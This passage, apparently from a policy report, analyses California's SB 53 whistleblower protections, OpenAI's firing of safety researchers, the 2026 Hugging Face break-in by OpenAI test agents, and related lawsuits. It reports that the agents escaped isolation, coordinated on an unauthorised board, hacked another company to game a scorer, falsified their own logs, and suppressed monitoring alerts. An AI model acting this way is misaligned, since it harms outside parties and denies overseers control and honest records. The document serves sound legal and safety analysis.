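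But companies write their own frameworks. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, and mostly leaves the standards to the developer. If a company promises a particular test before every release and then skips it, its staff have something definite to report, which a promise to take "appropriate measures" would not give them. A company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The defence is therefore strongest when a developer has made specific promises and weakest when its framework omits a new danger.

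### What 30 earlier whistleblowers did

The Act's designers had little evidence about how AI employees use whistleblower protections, but other industries have decades of experience with them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details about the person, the organisation and what happened. They preferred to leave an entry blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges.

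At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were mid-level staff or executives. At least 26 seemed to have moral reasons for acting, though some had other reasons too. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and between 13 and 17 damaged their careers. Four received death threats. Half took their first report to someone outside the organisation, and by their last report more than 80% had done so.

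Like a list of successful exposures, the sample includes only whistleblowers whose reports had an effect, and it favours famous ones. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and suspect that it explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since reporters like stories that name the whistleblower. The study cannot show which protections make people come forward. It is more useful as a description of what whistleblowers can expect, and the high rate of retaliation is hard to dismiss, even if less publicised cases went better.

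Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office offer financial rewards, protection from retaliation and a way to report anonymously. They also recommend that it have enough staff to deal with reports, publicise itself and advise people who are unsure whether to come forward. SB 53 provides some protection. It requires large companies to let staff report anonymously within the company, but has no detailed rules for anonymous reports to the state, although covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing hotline. The notices it requires will help staff learn that the law exists. The Act does not create a specialist office, set aside money to investigate reports or offer advice to employees.

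SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no rewards. The American financial regulators that Beri and Baker take as a model pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The same percentages would yield too little under SB 53, which limits penalties to $1 million per violation. A whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024. Money mattered in only eight of the 30 cases, but rewards were rarely on offer, so that figure probably understates how much rewards could do.

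Whistleblowers often start with a manager and go to outsiders when nothing happens. SB 53's whistleblower clauses protect a covered AI employee who goes from a manager to the Attorney General and then to a federal authority, but not one who goes to the press.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-in independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

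OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

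The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied going beyond what their jobs required. They described the break-in investigation as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time". Korbak said separately that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.

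Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still detect what a model is planning, chiefly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for a September article about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model.

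These accounts are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for what it considered careless handling of information, while Korbak thought he was doing what the investigation required. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policies in force at the time, and neither is public.

SB 53 might have protected the researchers only if they were covered employees and had disclosed the right kind of information to a listed recipient. Korbak and Balesni probably were covered, because both studied whether people could still monitor OpenAI's models, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is one kind of critical safety incident. Wang, a program manager, helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She would be a covered employee under a broad reading of the definition, but might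 not be under a narrow one. The Institute adds that the law covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law. The letter does not discuss the researchers' contracts.

It is harder to judge whether the content qualified. Korbak's messages to METR concerned a break-in that had already happened, and it is not known whether they described a continuing danger or a violation of the Act. The letter warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which could make a catastrophe more likely, but a trend across the industry is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger". On Wang's account, she reported an access problem she had and disclosed nothing about a catastrophic risk.

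The clearest obstacle is the choice of recipient. SB 53 does not protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is not the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a fellow employee. The general whistleblower law does not protect it either, because METR is not a government agency. Yet SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far those parties took part. It relies on outside evaluators to make the companies' claims believable, but protects neither the evaluators nor an employee who tells them more than the employer wanted. The working group's safe harbor for evaluators might have filled part of this gap.

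The researchers might have a claim based on what they said inside the company. If Balesni warned a board member or an executive about a specific catastrophic danger, that person could count as someone with authority over him. A court would then ask whether the warning contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for breaking its information rules. The open letter could not support a claim, because the three researchers sent it after losing their jobs.

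Reporting to the state would have put the researchers in a stronger position. Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An employee who told those investigators about a suspected violation would have had legal protection, whether or not they worked on safety. The researchers' letter does not mention SB 53 or any contact with the Attorney General.

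As an exposure, the dismissals are more like OpenAI's exit agreements than the tobacco papers. The public knows who lost their jobs and can easily understand the worry that a company has punished people for working with an inspector. But no internal document shows why OpenAI dismissed them, and officials have authority only if the law protected what the researchers did. Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. No law requires this, and the dismissals had not led to such a law by early December 2026.

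### Use of the law so far

No employee is publicly known to have won protection under the new clauses. A former xAI engineer has sued in a California court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* lists safety, discriminatory bias and other risks among those concerns, and its summary of the suit does not mention SB 53. Bias alone would not be a catastrophic risk, so the new clauses would protect him only if some of his other warnings were much more serious.

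People may be using the law even though no cases are known. Reports to the Attorney General are confidential, and an internal report that a company resolves may never reach the state. A law against retaliation may also work by deterring managers from firing whistleblowers, which would leave no public trace.

In February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The law would protect an OpenAI employee who gave the Attorney General evidence about the allegation, even if their job had nothing to do with safety. If an employee has done so, the public may learn of it only as part of a total in the Attorney General's first yearly report in 2027.

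## The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in. Two years earlier, the right-to-warn signatories had listed loss of control as a possible danger, and the break-in was a specific instance of it with a named victim. But it injured nobody, and Bonta sued under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that do not mention AI.

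### The attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents attacked it during ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this test had fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company intended the agents to work alone and offline, but many got around both restrictions, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face together for about two and a half days.

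The agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face's systems to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

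OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. At least a fifth of the agents studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all minor.

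The investigators took no payment, and their investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage the agents did or how well the company responded. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was at fault, which is the question in California's suit.

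The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. But by July 19 the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### How the facts came out

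Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI writes that on July 19 its own monitoring flagged unusual activity, that its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day, and that it notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The public record does not show which version is right. In both, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, and Hugging Face disclosed it first.

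OpenAI's first announcement left out many details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the break-in on July 23, and that the company promised a technical report the next day but gave no date for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also wanted $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence.

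OpenAI first described the message board on August 5 in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Until then people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). So it took more than six weeks for the public to learn that hundreds of agents had worked together.

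Other developers reported similar incidents. On August 6, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the firm it had hired to run the test (SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026)). Anthropic had also described models that went beyond their instructions and got into other companies' systems. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

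By early October, OpenAI was disclosing further activity by its agents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The complaint lists the kinds of target that OpenAI and outside parties had identified since July: databases of code that many applications depend on, informational websites, and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. In early October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On September 25 the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause ended on October 1 (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*).

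Most of what the public knows about the break-in therefore came from Hugging Face or OpenAI. METR supplied the most striking numbers, but at OpenAI's invitation. Reporters and executives at other companies pressed for answers that only OpenAI could give. Unlike in the tobacco case, no insider is publicly known to have leaked the main facts.

A company that reports its own accident can choose when to report it and how to describe it. In an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's July announcement as publicity first and an admission of fault second. That judgment seems too harsh for the August report, which includes facts that embarrass the company. One is that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related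 security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

### California's complaint

In 2025 Bonta helped clear OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. He announced a formal investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice served its subpoena on September 30. The suit followed 47 days later and names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

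The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and with constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI in fact deliberately left out safeguards while training and testing experimental models, and continued despite evidence that it could not contain them. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

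The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share, as when a factory fouls a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests put any computer connected to the internet at risk, and the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from those tests. Whether testing an AI model can be a nuisance appears to be a new question. A judge may find the danger too general or prefer to leave the question to the legislature.

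Both claims depend on what OpenAI knew. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He is trying to rule out the defence Samuel Massengill used, that the harm could not have been foreseen. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's dismissal of "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI.

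Some of the facts behind these allegations are not in dispute, because OpenAI published them.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | Bonta's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled July's security problem did not grasp this | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources |
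| Safeguards | The evaluation ran with fewer safeguards than public products have | OpenAI knew that its safeguards were inadequate and misled customers and the public about them |
| Openness | The company has published detailed technical and independent reports | OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but disclosed only 27 publicly |
| Cooperation | The company has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office | OpenAI obstructed the investigation and withheld details of the incidents |

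California still has to prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, and that its mistakes amount to more than carelessness.

The figure of 80 is the most important new fact in the complaint, but it is hard to interpret because it is Bonta's account of what OpenAI told his office, and the public cannot see how OpenAI counted. If most of the undisclosed incidents were minor, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it was not supposed to visit, OpenAI could reasonably say that they did not need separate announcements. Its silence would be very damaging, however, if several resembled the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents.

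The same uncertainty affects the charge of stonewalling. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. If Bonta is right, OpenAI showed more of its records to evaluators it invited than to a state with subpoena power. But the complaint gives only the state's side. Companies often argue over how much a subpoena covers, and 47 days is a short time to answer a broad one.

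### OpenAI's reply and the remedies

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI had earlier announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring.

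Meta's and Anthropic's disclosures support the point that OpenAI is not alone. This may help OpenAI against the claim that its practices were unfair, since a court could compare those practices with the rest of the industry's. The disclosures do not help much against the claim of deception, because if OpenAI told customers that its test environments were secure when it knew otherwise, it does not matter that other companies' environments leaked too. Bonta said in September that his office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*.

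The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up the profits from those practices. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance.

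A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, monitor its agents at all times and report each escape to the state. No legislature has imposed such detailed duties on frontier developers' internal testing. But the order would bind only OpenAI, much as the 1998 tobacco settlement bound only the companies that signed it. Other developers could go on testing as before until California sued them too.

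### Why the state relied on general law

Criminal hacking law does not easily cover an attack that nobody ordered. Hutchins pointed out that a person commits the offence only by knowingly breaking into a system. OpenAI's staff ran a test in which the agents had to exploit software, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the company meant them to attack Hugging Face.

SB 53 fits the case better than the older laws but is less useful to the state, because it does not say how securely a company must contain the models it tests. Its maximum penalty per violation is much higher, but the older laws let the state seek changes in conduct and the surrender of profits as well as penalties. They also cover promises about ordinary security, and in a claim over those promises the state would not have to show that anyone risked a catastrophe.

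SB 53 may still play a part in the suit. The complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, but the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state use it to enforce other laws. The allegation about the Preparedness Framework is close to an allegation that OpenAI broke its duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 53. The break-in injured nobody, so the loss of control alone did not make it a critical safety incident. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but access to five datasets falls far short of the scale of a catastrophic risk. There is also no public evidence that anyone was hurt by a theft of model weights.

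That leaves deception of the developer, which can count even if nobody is hurt. The agents falsified some records, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that wrote about doing so were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation with the same title, wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could argue that an agent that misleads a scorer is cheating on a test, not deceiving its developer. The state could answer that the developer used the scorer to check its models. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, since ExploitGym tests hacking.

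The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the break-in as a "warning shot" for the world would help the state show this, but the case based on the July records is still weak. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That conduct fits the definition much better because it interfered with how people supervise the agents.

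If the break-in qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the state, which would have put the deadline in early August. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI sent one. If the break-in did not qualify, California's law did not cover the best-known loss of control so far, even though the state had passed it partly to learn about such events.

Like the FDA in 1937, Bonta has to base part of his case on what the company told people about its product, because no law sets a standard for the testing itself. But his legal grounds are much stronger than the FDA's complaint about a misused word on a label, because a false promise about safety is a real wrong.

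### The four conditions

The July announcements, the August reports and the November complaint each revealed new facts, so the tests apply to them separately.

| Condition | Announcements, July 2026 | Reports, August 2026 | Complaint, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Present | Present |
| Damning internal document | Absent | Absent | Partly present |
| Standing authority | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present |
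| Graspable harm | Present | Present | Present |

Hugging Face counts as an identifiable victim because the public knows its name and OpenAI has admitted the attack. It could also do some of the things that make named victims useful, such as publishing evidence and talking to reporters. But few voters are likely to identify with an AI company, and Delangue's first requests were for technical details and computing power. The parents who campaigned for California's chatbot laws, by contrast, wanted legislators to protect other people's children, and could speak to voters who had never heard of the companies involved.

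The most embarrassing evidence in the August reports was the missed signs in May, but the reports do not meet the test for a damning internal document because OpenAI chose to publish them. The complaint comes closer because it describes an admission that the public cannot read, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that the company played the problem down. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, OpenAI's internal messages from May to July could show whether anyone understood the danger and hid it.

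Officials had more power here than they had over the risks in the right-to-warn letter. Bonta could demand records and sue without waiting for a new law, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first to use a subpoena. Duball mentions reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. None of these officials could have made OpenAI prove that its test environment was secure before running the test. California sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, while Mississippi took 16 days in the tobacco case, though it had a head start.

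By early December, the break-in had led to investigations, a lawsuit and changes to OpenAI's own practices, but no binding rule on how developers test their models. At the federal level, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. The lack of a binding rule is weak evidence that the exposure failed to bring about regulation, because less than five months had passed and Congress had taken more than eight months to act on the elixir deaths.

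### Whether loss of control became easier to grasp

The break-in gave people a way to picture losing control of an AI system without imagining the end of the world. The right-to-warn letter had offered nothing as concrete. One television headline in July, quoted by Straight Arrow, said that OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. Readers can understand that without knowing what a language model is. The motive, cheating on a test, is also easy to explain because most people have known someone who did it.

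The likeness to ordinary hacking also makes the event easier to dismiss. People have read about stolen data for years, and many of those thefts harmed far more people than this one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after OpenAI's announcement, said few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Both writers follow AI closely, so their alarm is weak evidence of how the general public reacted.

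Slovic argued that people take small accidents with unfamiliar technologies as a sign of worse to come, which is a reason to expect more concern about the break-in than the damage alone would justify. Here the sign was that hundreds of agents had worked together, against their instructions, without the company noticing. But this came out in August, after the first wave of headlines, and it takes longer to explain than a hack. The public may have formed its view of the break-in before hearing the most worrying facts.

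Bonta's approach involves a similar trade-off. By rejecting talk of rogue AI, he presents the break-in as a familiar kind of wrongdoing, in which a company takes a risk with other people's property and hides how bad the problem is. "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place," he said in a statement that Headwaters Wire quotes. A judge can apply that principle without deciding what the agents wanted, and voters can see whom to blame. But the statement also implies that proper safeguards exist and that OpenAI failed to use them. Boone reports that the complaint itself cites OpenAI research from early November, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If that is right, a court could order OpenAI to follow the best current practice and still not prevent another escape.

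## Internal papers and public admissions of AI developers

Four days before California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, four nonprofit groups asked the same San Francisco court to stop five frontier developers from building more advanced models. The groups had no leaked memo, and much of their case comes from what the companies and their leaders had already said in public. The tobacco companies' internal papers did so much damage when they came out because executives had publicly denied what their own staff had written in private. Leading figures in AI, by contrast, have warned for more than a decade that the technology could destroy civilisation, so a leak would reveal less.

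### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents that the press had reported. In these, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

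The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be "great companies created" in the meantime. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The plaintiffs also cite a paper by researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, who thought AI that matches human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity".

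The newest admission was two days old. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a registration statement, or S-1, describing its business and risks to investors. According to the complaint, Anthropic wrote in a November 10 amendment that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. This may be the plaintiffs' most useful quotation, because judges are more willing to forbid conduct when money could not repair the harm afterwards, and Anthropic had told investors that there might not be enough money to cover it.

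The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
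- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute forbids a company to build superhuman AI, so much of the case depends on the plaintiffs' further argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The plaintiffs must also show that they have standing to sue, because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

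The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer in court by November 13.

OpenAI's response to Florida suggests what an answer might look like. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own suit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits have partly met that objection by suing five companies, though an order would not apply to developers in China. A judge may also doubt that a court should halt an industry that Congress has chosen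 not to regulate. Slowing down also carries a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses four of the developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

The largest release of a frontier developer's internal papers so far came from a lawsuit between OpenAI's founders. Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and its investor Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. He wanted $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

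The most damaging exhibit was Brockman's private journal. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote afterwards that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a company that pursues both profit and a social purpose). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted the journal in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake was worth almost $30 billion.

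These notes concern money and a promise to a donor, but other exhibits were more personal. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, he texted Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Sam this is very bad." Altman's texts with a former executive inspired jokes and parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)).

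The trial produced some evidence about safety, most of it testimony. In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need to send a new model to the deployment safety board, which reviewed models internally before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without informing its members. The early test of GPT-4 in India, public knowledge since 2024, turned out to be one of the red flags that led to Altman's removal, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

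If Murati is right, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, misled a senior colleague to get around a safety check. That is serious, but it does not show that the model was dangerous or that anyone at OpenAI thought it was. Murati also told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart without him.

Musk's lawsuit revealed so little about danger partly because it was about a charity. Lawyers can usually obtain only records that bear on their claims, so his suit produced papers about corporate structure, whereas Minnesota's suit over smoking had produced papers about smoking. Musk's only expert witness on AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had broader concerns about threats to human existence. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* explains that the jury did not hear them in open court because OpenAI's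 lawyers objected and the judge limited his testimony.

Musk was also poorly placed to argue for safety. He testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, but he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI replied that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). He also admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, though his own company issues them.

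On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but that Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and the trial is not known to have led to any binding rule on AI safety.

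### Concealed knowledge, open admission and broken promises

The tobacco papers showed that the companies knew of a danger and concealed it. Such evidence gives people two reasons for anger, the danger and the lie. In court, it can support a fraud claim and punitive damages. It may also allow a late suit to proceed, because the deadline for suing often runs from the day the victim knew, or should have known, of the wrong. No public record shows a frontier developer concealing knowledge of a catastrophic danger in this way.

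The nonprofits rely mainly on *open admission*. A company that announces a danger looks more honest than one that hides it, and part of the blame passes to officials who heard the warning and did nothing. For a plaintiff, the admission removes the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The plaintiff must still prove that the company had a duty to the people it harmed, that it acted unreasonably, and that its conduct caused the damage. Remarks about the end of the world are also very general, so Altman's comment in 2015 does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew in July 2026 that a particular test environment would leak. An announcement made years ago may also have started the time limit for filing a lawsuit.

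Murati described a *gap between promise and practice*, and Bonta alleges one when he says that OpenAI broke its assurances about secure testing. The Florida Attorney General similarly accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety "despite knowing the danger". People can blame a company for breaking its word without understanding how a model works or agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A state suing for deception can often win without proving that the product injured anyone. But such a case depends on what the company promised, so a cautious company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

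Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's exit agreements were embarrassing but belong to none of these groups. They showed what managers had permitted or demanded, but not what the managers knew about a danger.

The trial exhibits and the nonprofits' complaint both meet the four conditions less fully than the tobacco papers did. The complaint needs two columns because it covers both attacks that have happened and a catastrophe that has not.

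| Condition | Musk v. OpenAI exhibits | Complaint: past attacks | Complaint: future catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Partly present | Present | Absent |
| Damning internal document | Partly present | Absent | Absent |
| Standing authority | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Graspable harm | Present | Present | Partly present |

Musk was a named victim, but no court decided whether OpenAI had wronged him. Brockman's journal suggests that he and Altman hid their intentions from a donor, but a damning document must also show that what was hidden was a danger, and their intentions were not. State attorneys general can enforce charities' promises, but in 2023 no regulator could penalise OpenAI merely for skipping its own safety review. Neither the nonprofits' nuisance claim nor Bonta's has been tested.

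The complaint exposes little. Its opening pages draw on news articles, speeches and company publications, nearly all of which were already public. It is better understood as a test of whether public admissions can help a plaintiff in court the way leaked papers helped the states that sued tobacco companies.

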